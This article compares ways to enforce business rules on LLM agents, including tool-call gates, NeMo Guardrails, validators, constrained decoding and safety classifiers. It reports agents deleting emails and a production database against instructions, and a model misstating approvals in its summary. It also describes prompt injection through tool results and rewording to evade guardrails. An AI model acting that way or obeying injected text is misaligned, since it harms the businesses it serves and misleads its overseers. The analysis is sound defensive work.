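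- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken make the reservation eligible.
- The baggage gate blocks updates that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

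Both versions of the agent had the policy in the prompt, so the experiment compares a prompt alone with a prompt plus gates. Each version ran every task five times, for 250 trials.

| Agent | Successes, prompt only | Successes, prompt and gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with 15 new seeds | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) |
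| GPT-5.2 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) |

The repeat with new seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) makes luck an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o mini's gain. It reused the same 50 tasks, so it does not test whether the gates would help on others. The result for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, is less certain because nobody repeated it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

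The gates improved consistency even more than average success. With them, GPT-4o mini got 13 tasks right in all five trials, up from four.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* provides some independent support with a second implementation. Its gate on the same airline domain blocked 33 calls, including 14 ineligible cancellations, and raised the single-attempt success rate by 15 percentage points.

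The airline tasks suit gates unusually well. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that the agent has to refuse the customer's request in 24 of the 50 tasks. On those tasks, blocking a call often leaves the database in the correct state. The same gates would have far fewer chances to raise the success rate in a shop where nearly every customer asks for something permitted.

### Where the gain came from

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mostly on tasks where a gate actually rejected something. It does:

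| Agent and tasks | Prompt only | Prompt and gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 18 of 130 | 43 of 130 |
| GPT-4o mini, the other 24 tasks | 56 of 120 | 62 of 120 |
| GPT-5.2, 18 tasks where a gate fired | 30 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| GPT-5.2, the other 32 tasks | 123 of 160 | 119 of 160 |

For GPT-4o mini, 25 of the 31 extra successes came from tasks where a gate fired, and chance could explain the other six. Yet two thirds of the gated trials on those tasks still failed. Blocking a wrong call doesn't ensure that the agent then makes the right one. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five trials. GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without them on three of the tasks where gates fired.

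Some of the gain may come from the rejection message, which names the rule the model broke. Reddy and colleagues did not separate the effect of this message from the effect of the block. They also did not test whether a more forceful prompt, or an instruction to reflect before acting, would have worked as well.

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) tested prompt-side changes on GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o mini, using the airline tasks of the original τ-bench. With ordinary tool calling, the agent succeeded 42.4% of the time and scored 20.0% for *k* = 5. Self-reflection raised the success rate to 44.8% but didn't change the *k* = 5 score. Reformulating the agent's input raised the two figures to 45.2% and 30.0%. Prompt-side changes can therefore recover some consistency, and they might achieve part of what the gates did. The models and task versions differ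 too much to estimate how large a part.

Gates should add nothing where the tools already enforce the policy. The researchers checked this on eight tasks from τ²-bench's retail domain, where tools respond to forbidden requests by returning an error and changing nothing. With gates, successes went from 40 to 37 out of 64 trials. Chance could explain the difference, though a bug in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. When possible, it is better to put the check inside the tool. If the shop controls the code of `issue_refund`, that function can reject the $450 refund itself. A separate gate makes more sense when somebody else owns the tool, or when the shop wants its rules in one place.

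### A gate can be reliably wrong

The audit that exposed the faulty baggage check covered these four gates and a fifth, for basic economy tickets, which the researchers left out of the main set. They also removed one gate at a time from the set of five and measured the change in success:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
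| Read-first | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

Without this audit, the baggage gate would have seemed to contribute to a successful result. If the gate wrongly blocks a customer's legitimate request, it will block that request every time, whereas a model with the rule in its prompt might allow it on the second attempt.

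Some false blocks are easier to recover from than others. When the read-first gate stops a permitted change, the agent can read the record and propose the change again, but it has no similar remedy if the baggage gate uses the wrong allowance.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. The audit strongly supports the gate's precision, but the removal test is weaker evidence for this conclusion. Removing the gate lowered success by only two points, or five of 250 trials, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for the removals. Success rose by four points without the passenger gate, even though that gate never made a mistake. That could be noise, or the agent may have handled correct refusals badly. An airline might want the passenger gate anyway, since a failed conversation usually does less harm than a forbidden change to a booking.

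The gates fail open, meaning they allow an action when the check itself fails. This suits an experiment better than a shop, where a $450 refund would go out whenever the approval database failed to respond. A customer who found an input that crashes the check could use it to bypass the check.

### What shifts compliance with a prompted rule

The wording of a request can greatly change how often a model breaks a rule. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models a tool for making transfers and a limit of $1,000 per transfer. Mistral 7B broke the limit on none of the plain requests, but on 76% of those that presented the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. Llama 3.1 70B broke it on 63% of the plain requests and 85% of the others. When the researchers removed the tool but kept the same prompts, Llama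 never gave advice that broke the policy.

Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the rates are a poor guide to how a new agent would behave, but one example is still useful. When asked to move $2,000, a model refused if it had no tools, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000, although the policy expressly prohibited splitting. A gate that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both, just as the crude refund check misses call C.

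An agent's own correct decisions can also lead it to break a rule later. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models small enough to run on a single graphics card. One of their tasks involves a rule similar to the refund rule. The agent handles ten refund requests, and the seventh exceeds its $200 limit without a manager's approval. The third request is an ordinary small refund in one version of the task and, in the other, a large refund that a named manager has approved, so paying it is correct.

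Across this task and two similar ones, about deleting files and removing software packages, all 13 models broke the rule more often after the approved exception. The size of the effect varied enormously:

| Model | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a correct exception |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 84 of 1,536 | 813 of 1,536 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 192 | 45 of 192 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 1,536 | 4 of 1,536 |

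These tests are an imperfect test of prompted rules because the prompt did not state the rule, and the models had to infer it from the records. But the researchers also ran four of the models on τ²-bench's telecom domain and added to the written policy a rule against lifting a line's suspension after the contract has ended. The effect persisted in all four. Nemotron-3.5's violations rose from 18 to 237 in 384 trials, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 2 to 19 in 768.

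The agents' own summaries would mislead an auditor. After one run, Qwen3.5-9B reported that a manager had approved two large refunds, of $2,150 and $2,400, when the manager had approved only the first. When the earlier request was ordinary, the same model noticed that the $2,400 refund lacked approval and asked what to do.

Writing each item's approval status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, and restating the rule helped less. The models mostly had the rule but failed to apply it to the case at hand. But Tian and colleagues note that a system with each item's true status could simply block the action.

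Small violation rates also add up when people can try again. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* per attempt, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one violation in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

At *p* = 0.05, the chance of at least one failure passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. The researchers measured this effect directly by sending the same forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session. Nemotron-3.5 complied at least once in 18% of cases without the earlier exception and in 75% with it. A customer whom the shop's agent refuses can also open a new chat and try again.

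### Two agents that had written instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It had done this well for weeks on a small test inbox. In her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking, although the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempted deletion. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

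According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. If she is right, the rule was no longer in the model's input, so the model did not consider and reject it. A check on the delete function would still have applied, because it does not depend on what the conversation contains.

The second case, in April, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. According to a post by the founder, described in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the deletion took about nine seconds and removed the production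 database and the backups stored on the volume. Railway later restored the data from separate backups.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. But the rule, as quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, is about destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface. The rule was plainly meant to cover this too, but a gate that enforced its wording and checked only git commands would have missed the deletion.

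Railway's chief executive said the agent held an access token with full permissions and had used an old entry point that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions. Railway has since added the delay there. As in the retail domain, the remedy puts the protection inside the tool, where it works regardless of which agent calls it or what that agent's prompt contains.

### Calls B and D

Suppose the refund rule is in the shop agent's prompt and `issue_refund` accepts any amount. A good current model will probably refuse call B, the $450 refund without approval, because the limit is clear and the amount is well above it. The risk of a mistake is higher if the agent has just paid a large refund that a manager did approve. If it issues the call B refund anyway, the money is paid out and the log contains no error.

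A gate checks the order's refund total and the approval record and rejects the call, as the AgentSpec rule did. The agent can then explain the limit to the customer and ask a manager.

Call D is harder to handle with a prompt because the customer writes that a manager has approved the refund. The rule permits approved refunds, so a model that accepts this claim can follow the rule and still issue a refund wrongly. The developer can add an instruction to verify every approval, but the model has to follow it each time. In one τ²-bench airline task, the customer similarly claims that the airline has already approved a forbidden cancellation.

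Reddy and colleagues report results for another deceptive task, in which the customer gives a false time to make a forbidden cancellation look acceptable. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, but at most once in 16 without them. The gate's check does not use the customer's message, so persuasion cannot change the result. The gate would reject call D for the same reason as call B, provided that only managers can write to the approval record.

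### What prompts do better

A prompt can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Given the instruction "Never pay out more than $200 on an order without approval", the model may recognise that the rule applies to call E, where the refund goes through the general payment tool. A gate on `issue_refund` would miss that call because it only checks calls to `issue_refund`. The instruction also applies to tools that the shop adds later, before anyone has written gates for them.

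Some policies can't become gates. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can decide from the call and the current state, which excludes anything that requires legal interpretation or human judgement. For example, a shop may want its agent to be patient with an upset customer, to notice that a complaint about a lamp describes a dangerous electrical fault, or to admit when it isn't sure. These instructions have to be given to a model that can interpret language.

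Prompts also take very little effort to write and change, although the model has to process the text again on every pass. They spare the customer some frustration, because an agent that has read the refund rule can mention the limit at the start of the conversation. If the shop deleted the rule from the prompt because a gate now enforced it, the agent would keep promising people $450 and then have to retract the offer.

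## NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI: rules on the conversation and on the output text

An agent with the refund rule in its prompt may not mention the limit early in the conversation. A dialogue script gives the developer more control, because software keeps the conversation on a set path. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails is built around such scripts. Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library, instead checks the form and content of the model's output.

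### From a message to a reply

Developers write scripts for NeMo Guardrails in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* describes three main kinds of block. A user block names a type of user message and gives a few examples. A bot block names a reply and gives its wording. A flow block sets the order of messages, replies and function calls. The name of a message type, such as `request refund`, is its canonical form and stands for what the user means, however they phrase it.

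NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* sets out what happens when a message arrives:

1. The toolkit searches for the five example messages closest in meaning. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then puts the five examples and the conversation so far into a prompt, and an LLM writes the canonical form.
2. If a flow specifies what comes after that form, the toolkit takes the next step from the flow. If none does, it retrieves the five most relevant flows and an LLM predicts the next step. A step is either a reply or an action, which is a call to a function.
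3. If the step is a reply and the developer has written its wording, the toolkit uses that wording. Otherwise, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an LLM writes the reply from similar examples.

The flow is fixed, but an LLM decides whether it applies. Because the LLM isn't limited to a closed list, it might write `ask for money back`, which no flow mentions, and the refund flow would not start. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* includes a setting that interprets messages by embeddings alone. This saves an LLM call, but similarity between embeddings is still an estimate of what the customer meant.

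### The refund rule as a flow

Suppose the customer enters the order and the amount in a form, and the shop's software passes them to the toolkit as variables. The rule could look like this:

```
define user request refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Please refund my order"

define bot explain approval
  "A manager has to approve refunds above $200 per order."

define flow refund
  user request refund
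  $blocked = execute refund_blocked(order=$order, amount=$amount)
  if $blocked
    bot explain approval
  else
    execute issue_refund(order=$order, amount=$amount, account=$account)
    bot confirm refund
```

`refund_blocked` is an ordinary Python function that looks up the order's refund total and any approval, as the AgentSpec predicates did. It blocks calls B and C, and the customer gets the explanation. No LLM takes part in either decision once the flow has started.

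But the flow may not start. A customer might write, "The lamp arrived smashed and you've charged me $450", and the LLM might label this `report damaged item`. The worst result is an unhelpful reply if only the flow can call `issue_refund`, but if the model can also call it as a tool, it can pay out the $450 without running the flow. An LLM-predicted step could cause the same problem because, according to NVIDIA's guide, the next step can be an action whether a flow or an LLM selected it. The shop should therefore repeat the check inside the function that pays the refund.

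Flows are good at keeping the steps of a conversation in order. The shop can require the agent to ask for the order number, then explain the limit, before discussing how to refund the money. A rule on `issue_refund` can't enforce this sequence because it applies only when the agent proposes a payment. Flows also keep an agent on topic. If the developer maps political questions to a stock refusal, every message that the LLM recognises as political gets that refusal. A tester can check each branch without running a model by supplying the canonical forms by hand.

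### Five kinds of rail

NeMo Guardrails calls its guardrails rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* sorts them by where they apply:

- Input rails check the user's message before it reaches the model.
- Retrieval rails filter documents that the system has fetched for the model to use.
- Dialogue rails are flows like the one above.
- Execution rails check function calls, their arguments and their results.
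- Output rails check the model's reply before the user receives it.

A rail of any kind can contain a text pattern, a Python function, a trained classifier or a question to an LLM, and these differ much more than the five positions do. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide for customers of its AI platform, gives several examples. One input rail uses a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to block any message containing words such as "password" or "token". It runs without an LLM and always gives the same verdict for the same message. It would also block a customer who writes "I forgot my password". Another rail in the same demonstration blocks messages containing personal data, such as the test message "My name is John Smith".

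Red Hat's self-check rail sends an LLM a list of ten conditions, and the LLM answers yes or no to whether the message should be blocked. This can catch an abusive message that contains no word on any blocklist. It is hard to audit because a logged "yes" doesn't show which condition the message broke, whereas an auditor can rerun the regular expression on a message it blocked and find the matching word.

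An output rail on text acts too late to stop a refund. It could block the sentence "I have refunded $450", but the harness would already have made the payment.

### What the current version adds for tool calls

NeMo Guardrails began as a toolkit for chatbots and has since added checks on the tool calls a model proposes. These checks come in two versions that run on different engines.

The default engine can run a developer's own flow between the model's tool call and its execution. The shop could write:

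```
define flow check refund call
  $allowed = execute check_refund(tool_calls=$tool_calls)
  if not $allowed
    bot explain approval
    stop
```

This flow runs on every tool call that passes through the toolkit and doesn't depend on a canonical form. `check_refund` can read the same records as `refund_blocked`, so calls B and C both fail the check, however the customer phrased the request. The flow is in effect an AgentSpec rule in another syntax. Its trigger is a proposed tool call, its predicate is written in Python, and its enforcement action is to stop the call.

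The newer engine, IORails, has a built-in check for tool calls that needs no programming. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, each call must name a tool that the developer has declared, and its arguments must fit the tool's JSON Schema, a standard description of required fields and allowed values. The check runs locally without an LLM and fails closed, so a malformed call stops the request. B and C would both pass because each is a properly formed call to a declared tool.

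IORails is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. The shop can't combine IORails' built-in check with the custom flow above, because IORails accepts only its own flow names for tool calls. Any other name, including a typo, makes the toolkit fall back to the default engine, which doesn't run the built-in check. By default, the toolkit only logs a warning when this happens. Developers can make it raise an error instead, and should do so if they rely on the check. The program that sends a request can also turn off the tool checks for that request, so the shop has to prevent customers from using this option.

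Prompt injection can get past the text rails in IORails. Suppose a delivery company's tracking page contains hidden text telling the agent to refund $450. When the tracking tool returns the page, IORails checks that the result is well formed and belongs to an earlier call, but doesn't check its content for safety. If the model responds with a refund call and no text, the output rails don't run either. The only remaining check is whether the call fits the schema, which it does.

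The default engine has a similar weakness. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that tool results skip the input rails and that the toolkit trusts them by default. In its demonstration, a lookup tool returns "BOMB ME" as a client's ID. An agent with only input rails repeats this to the user, and adding an output rail stops it. An output rail on the final reply can block offensive text, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made. Red Hat offers a separate service that a harness can use to check tool results before the model reads them.

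A check can also fail without anyone noticing. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, until version 0.24.0 NeMo Guardrails treated a content-safety response it couldn't parse as a successful check. A checking service also returned a pass when the requested rails couldn't run on the messages it received. Logs from earlier versions might therefore show passes for checks that never took place.

### Deterministic, or a set of classifiers?

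Researchers describe NeMo Guardrails in ways that are hard to reconcile. Palumbo and colleagues list it as having deterministic enforcement, which they define as a guarantee that adversarial inputs cannot bypass it. *AgentTrust* describes NeMo Guardrails' rails as conditions based on keywords or LLM classifiers. Elsewhere, the paper groups NeMo Guardrails with tools that match text patterns and are easy to defeat by disguising a command. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says the system's effectiveness depends heavily on its search for similar examples.

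Each description fits some parts of the toolkit:

| Part | What decides | Can rewording change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical form | Embedding search and an LLM | Yes |
| Next step, if a flow covers it | Colang interpreter | No, once the canonical form is fixed |
| Next step, if no flow covers it | An LLM | Yes |
| Self-check rail | An LLM | Yes |
| Regular-expression rail | A text pattern | Yes, by avoiding the pattern |
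| Function that looks up refund records | Python code | No |
| Schema check on a tool call | Validation code | No |

FORGE's label is right for the interpreter, the schema check and functions that read reliable records, but wrong for a safety policy that depends on a canonical form, because an attacker can look for wording that the LLM misclassifies. The definition also combines determinism with resistance to evasion, and a rule can have the first without the second. A regular expression that blocks the word "password" is deterministic, yet a customer can get around it by writing "passcode".

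*AgentTrust*'s description fits typical input and output rails but does not cover functions that query a database. To judge how robust a particular configuration is, a developer has to check what makes the decision for each rule.

### What the measurements cover

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models produced canonical forms for 231 banking messages covering 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right form for 77% of the messages when given every available example, and for 50% when given one example per intent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 38%, largely because it invented its own names for intents. Its score rose to 73% when forms close in meaning also counted as correct. Current models would presumably do much better, but developers still have to choose between exact matching, which misses paraphrases, and loose matching, which can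 confuse two similar requests.

The researchers also tested LLM-based input and output rails on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. For text-davinci-003, the rails raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24% to 97%, but also blocked 5% of the helpful ones. The gain was smaller for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already refused 93% of the harmful prompts without the rails and blocked about 99% with them. The researchers advise against using the toolkit as the only safeguard where safety is at stake.

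*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports a more recent test, in security monitoring. It compared an unprotected LLM with one behind NeMo Guardrails' default rails, which were deliberately not tuned to the attacks. The unprotected model recognised 50 of 200 adversarial inputs. The protected one caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one harmless log entry, a false-block rate of 0.1%.

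The input rail caught all 189 attacks that were blocked, so the experiment measures how well an LLM recognises attacks and has little bearing on Colang flows. Eleven attacks got through, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it.

The rails raised the median response time from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, because a message that passed the input rail needed three LLM calls, one after another. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because the unprotected model only had to give a brief classification. NVIDIA reports a much smaller delay of about half a second for up to five guardrails, but those ran in parallel on graphics processors. It also reports that they raised policy compliance by a factor of 1.5. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so we can't tell from the ratio how many violations remained.

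None of these tests measured whether the toolkit stops a forbidden tool call. The evidence from the airline gates is more relevant to the refund rule, since `check_refund` would work the same way.

### Guardrails AI: validators and what follows a failure

Guardrails AI runs a model's output through validators, which are functions that accept or reject a value. The developer describes the expected structure, usually as a Python class, and attaches validators to the whole output or to single fields. Some validators check that a date has the right format, a number lies within a range or a text matches a regular expression. Others use trained models, to detect toxic language for instance, and make the same kinds of mistakes as any classifier. NeMo Guardrails can also run Guardrails AI validators as rails.

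The developer chooses what happens when a value fails. Suppose a validator rejects the $450 in call B:

| Action on failure | What the library does | Effect on the $450 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Sends the model its output and the error message | The model may correct the call or make another mistake |
| Fix | Substitutes a value that the validator supplies | The shop might pay $200, which nobody requested |
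| Filter | Removes the value that failed | The call has no amount |
| Refuse | Discards the whole output | Nothing is left to execute |
| Raise an error | Passes an error to the calling program | The refund stops if the harness handles the error properly |

Automatic fixes work well for formatting. If the model writes a date as 5/12/2026 and the tool needs 2026-12-05, code can convert it, provided the developer knows which number is the day. Automatic fixes are riskier for amounts of money. Cutting a $450 refund to $200 would satisfy the refund rule on a fresh order, but the customer would receive a partial refund that neither they nor a manager had agreed to. Raising an error is the safest choice for refunds.

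Checks on form are exact and take little compute. The customer's wording doesn't affect whether an amount counts as a number. A developer can test a schema with a few hundred valid and invalid calls in well under a second, and repeating the test will give the same results. These checks also catch a common failure, in which the agent leaves out a required field or calls a tool that doesn't exist.

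### Masking tokens so that only valid output can appear

A validator finds errors after the model has written them, whereas grammar-constrained decoding prevents format errors as the model writes. Constrained decoding requires access to the step that selects each token, so the software that runs the model has to support it.

The developer supplies a grammar, often derived from a JSON Schema. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to every possible next token *t*. The software works out the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

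*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) for *t* in *A*, with the sum over all *u* in *A*

*p*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise

For example, the grammar allows a digit after `"amount":` but masks a letter. If the model finishes before reaching a length limit, its output is certain to fit the grammar.

Masking can also force a model to take an action it would otherwise have declined. Suppose the customer demands $450, and the model assigns probability 0.9 to a token that begins an apology and 0.06 to the opening brace of a refund call. If the grammar permits only refund calls, the brace is the only allowed token, so its probability becomes 1 and the model has to complete a refund call. The developer can avoid this by also allowing a refusal or a question to the customer in the grammar.

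Limits on numbers can go wrong in a similar way. The regular expression `[1-9][0-9]?|1[0-9][0-9]|200` allows only whole amounts from 1 to 200, so a call for $450 cannot appear. But if the model produces numbers one digit at a time and would otherwise write 450, it writes 4 and then 5, and the grammar masks the 0 because 450 is too large. The number has to end at 45, so the shop refunds $45.

### A perfectly formed refund that the policy forbids

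Here is call B as the harness might receive it:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "A-1042", "amount": 450, "account": "card-77"}}
```

The tool exists, every field is present and each value has the right type, but the text doesn't show whether a manager has approved the refund. Call C would look just as harmless with 150 in place of 450, because the call doesn't include the earlier refund. A better grammar couldn't supply these missing facts, which are in the shop's database.

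Adding a maximum of 200 to the schema only recreates the crude check on single amounts. To apply the actual rule, the developer has to write a validator that reads the records:

```
class RefundAllowed(Validator):
    def validate(self, call, metadata):
        total = refunds.total_for(call["order"]) + call["amount"]
        if total > 200 and not approvals.cover(call["order"], total):
            return FailResult(error_message="A manager must approve this refund.")
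        return PassResult()
```

The three versions give different verdicts:

| Check | Call B | Call C | $450 with a recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields and types only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Schema with a maximum of 200 | Blocked | Passes | Wrongly blocked |
| `RefundAllowed` | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

### When a validator becomes a policy check

`RefundAllowed` uses an output-checking library, but it does the same job as an AgentSpec predicate or one of the airline gates. It is a check at the action boundary if the harness applies it to every refund call and executes only calls that pass. Other frameworks support such checks explicitly. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails*, documentation for a set of Java extensions, describes validators that run on a tool's arguments and can enforce business rules as well as formats. It also suggests using them to limit how often an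 agent calls an expensive tool, which requires counting earlier calls.

You therefore can't tell much about how well a rule will hold from the name of the library. A schema on `issue_refund` is at the action boundary but lacks the order's history. A validator with full database access doesn't check the refund if the developer attaches it to the chat reply. A result can also go out of date. If the harness validates a refund now and executes it an hour later, a colleague may have refunded the same order in the meantime.

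Like the AgentSpec rule, `RefundAllowed` misses call E if the harness applies it only to `issue_refund`.

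## Llama Guard and its successors: trained classifiers as guardrails

`RefundAllowed` works because a programmer can write the refund rule as a sum and a database lookup. It is much harder to write code that tests whether an email contains personal information or whether a message encourages violence. A classifier guardrail learns these distinctions from labelled examples.

### From a taxonomy to a verdict

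Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is the model that most later classifiers build on or compare themselves with. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from Llama 2, a general language model, and trained it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 exchanges that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. It decides as follows:

1. Software fills in a template with a taxonomy (a list of harm categories with descriptions) and the conversation to check. The original taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm.
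2. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. After "unsafe" it lists the codes of the categories that apply.
3. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score *s* between 0 and 1.
4. The guardrail blocks the text if *s* ≥ *θ*, where *θ* is the threshold.

During training, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the template and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to judge by the categories listed in the template, so a developer can edit them without retraining.

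Lowering *θ* catches more violations and blocks more harmless cases. Ray measured this trade on 60 labelled tool calls, using a small general model, Qwen2.5-3B, that rated each call's risk from 0 to 100. Ray set the threshold for three different target miss rates:

| Target miss rate | Actual miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% |

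Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a model that better separates violations from compliant calls. At the 10% target, the 7B version of the same model missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls.

### Llama Guard on an agent's actions

Ray also tested a later version, Llama-Guard-3-8B, using the model's own "safe" or "unsafe" answers. On the 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the compliant calls. On material from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it flagged 54% of the violations, with a false-block rate of 10%.

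The AgentDojo figure is rough because the test included only 35 violations, all of them attackers' goals. The model flagged 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The test items were also instructions alone, without the tool calls an agent would make in response.

Still, the taxonomy gives reason to expect a drop. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, including violent crimes, defamation, hate and elections. Nearly all of them concern the subject of a text, and only "code interpreter abuse" is about using a tool. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the tool-use part of the training data covered search calls and code interpreter abuse. A refund call looks the same whether or not a manager has approved it, so classifying its content would not show whether it broke an approval rule.

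*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is permitted while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Qwen3Guard is trained to classify content by a fixed safety taxonomy, not to check permissions. It allowed all 80 permitted requests in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, a miss rate of 90%.

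A classifier that screens only the agent's replies can also miss harmful actions, because a model can refuse a harmful request in text and still carry it out through a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found such cases in all six models they tested, and 219 remained even with system prompts that stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of the safety of its tool calls.

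A learned judge can use evidence about whether a call was authorised, if it receives that evidence and is capable enough to use it. Ray built 123 pairs in which the proposed call was identical, but the instruction behind it came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. The 7B model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while the 3B model gave both versions the same score in 108.

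### TS-Guard: training on tool calls

The obvious remedy is to train on actions. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, collected records of agents at work and labelled each tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. They then trained a 7B model, TS-Guard, on about 2,200 of these steps. Before each call runs, TS-Guard receives the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then makes three judgements:

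- whether the user's request is harmful;
- whether the call is connected to an injected instruction;
- whether the call itself is safe, controversial or unsafe.

Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward that started at 1 and fell by one third for each of three judgements the model got wrong. Rewarding all three judgements gave better results than rewarding the safety verdict alone.

The paper reports accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and recall. One can work back from these to the false-block rate. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of unsafe calls caught and the second is the share of safe calls wrongly flagged, with controversial calls counted as unsafe:

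| Source of the calls | Llama-Guard-3-8B | GPT-4o with a prompt | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22% / 4% | 100% / 62% | 89% / 7% |
| Agent Security Bench | 15% / 8% | 60% / 29% | 94% / 4% |
| AgentHarm | 81% / 18% | 96% / 78% | 97% / 46% |

Training classifiers on actions works. Llama Guard does well only on AgentHarm, where many user requests are worded in openly harmful terms. On AgentDojo tool calls, it catches a far smaller share than the 54% Ray measured on bare instructions.

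TS-Guard flags nearly half of the safe calls in AgentHarm, which is not apparent from its headline accuracy of 85%. It performs best on the benchmark that supplied most of its training data, although the test used different domains. AgentDojo is the fairer test because it supplied no training data.

The system's response to a flag also affects safety and task completion. With a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, injected attacks succeeded 56% of the time without TS-Guard, and the agent completed 27% of its tasks. Ending the run whenever TS-Guard raised a flag cut attack success to about 1%, but task completion fell to 21%. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's analysis and could choose another action, attack success was again about 1%, and the agent completed 43% of its tasks. Much of the benefit came from the analysis. In a similar test on Agent Security Bench with a different agent, attacks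 succeeded 26% of the time when the feedback contained only the safety verdict, compared with 7% when it contained the full analysis.

### When one call in a hundred is forbidden

Benchmarks contain many violations, whereas a working shop should have few. Suppose that 1 call in 100 is forbidden and the shop uses a guardrail with Llama Guard's better result, 85% detection and 9% false blocks. Out of 10,000 calls:

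- 100 are forbidden, and the guardrail blocks 85 of them;
- 9,900 are compliant, and the guardrail blocks 891 of them.

Of 976 blocks, 85 are right, or 8.7%. In general, if *q* is the share of calls that are forbidden, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-block rate,

P(forbidden | blocked) = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

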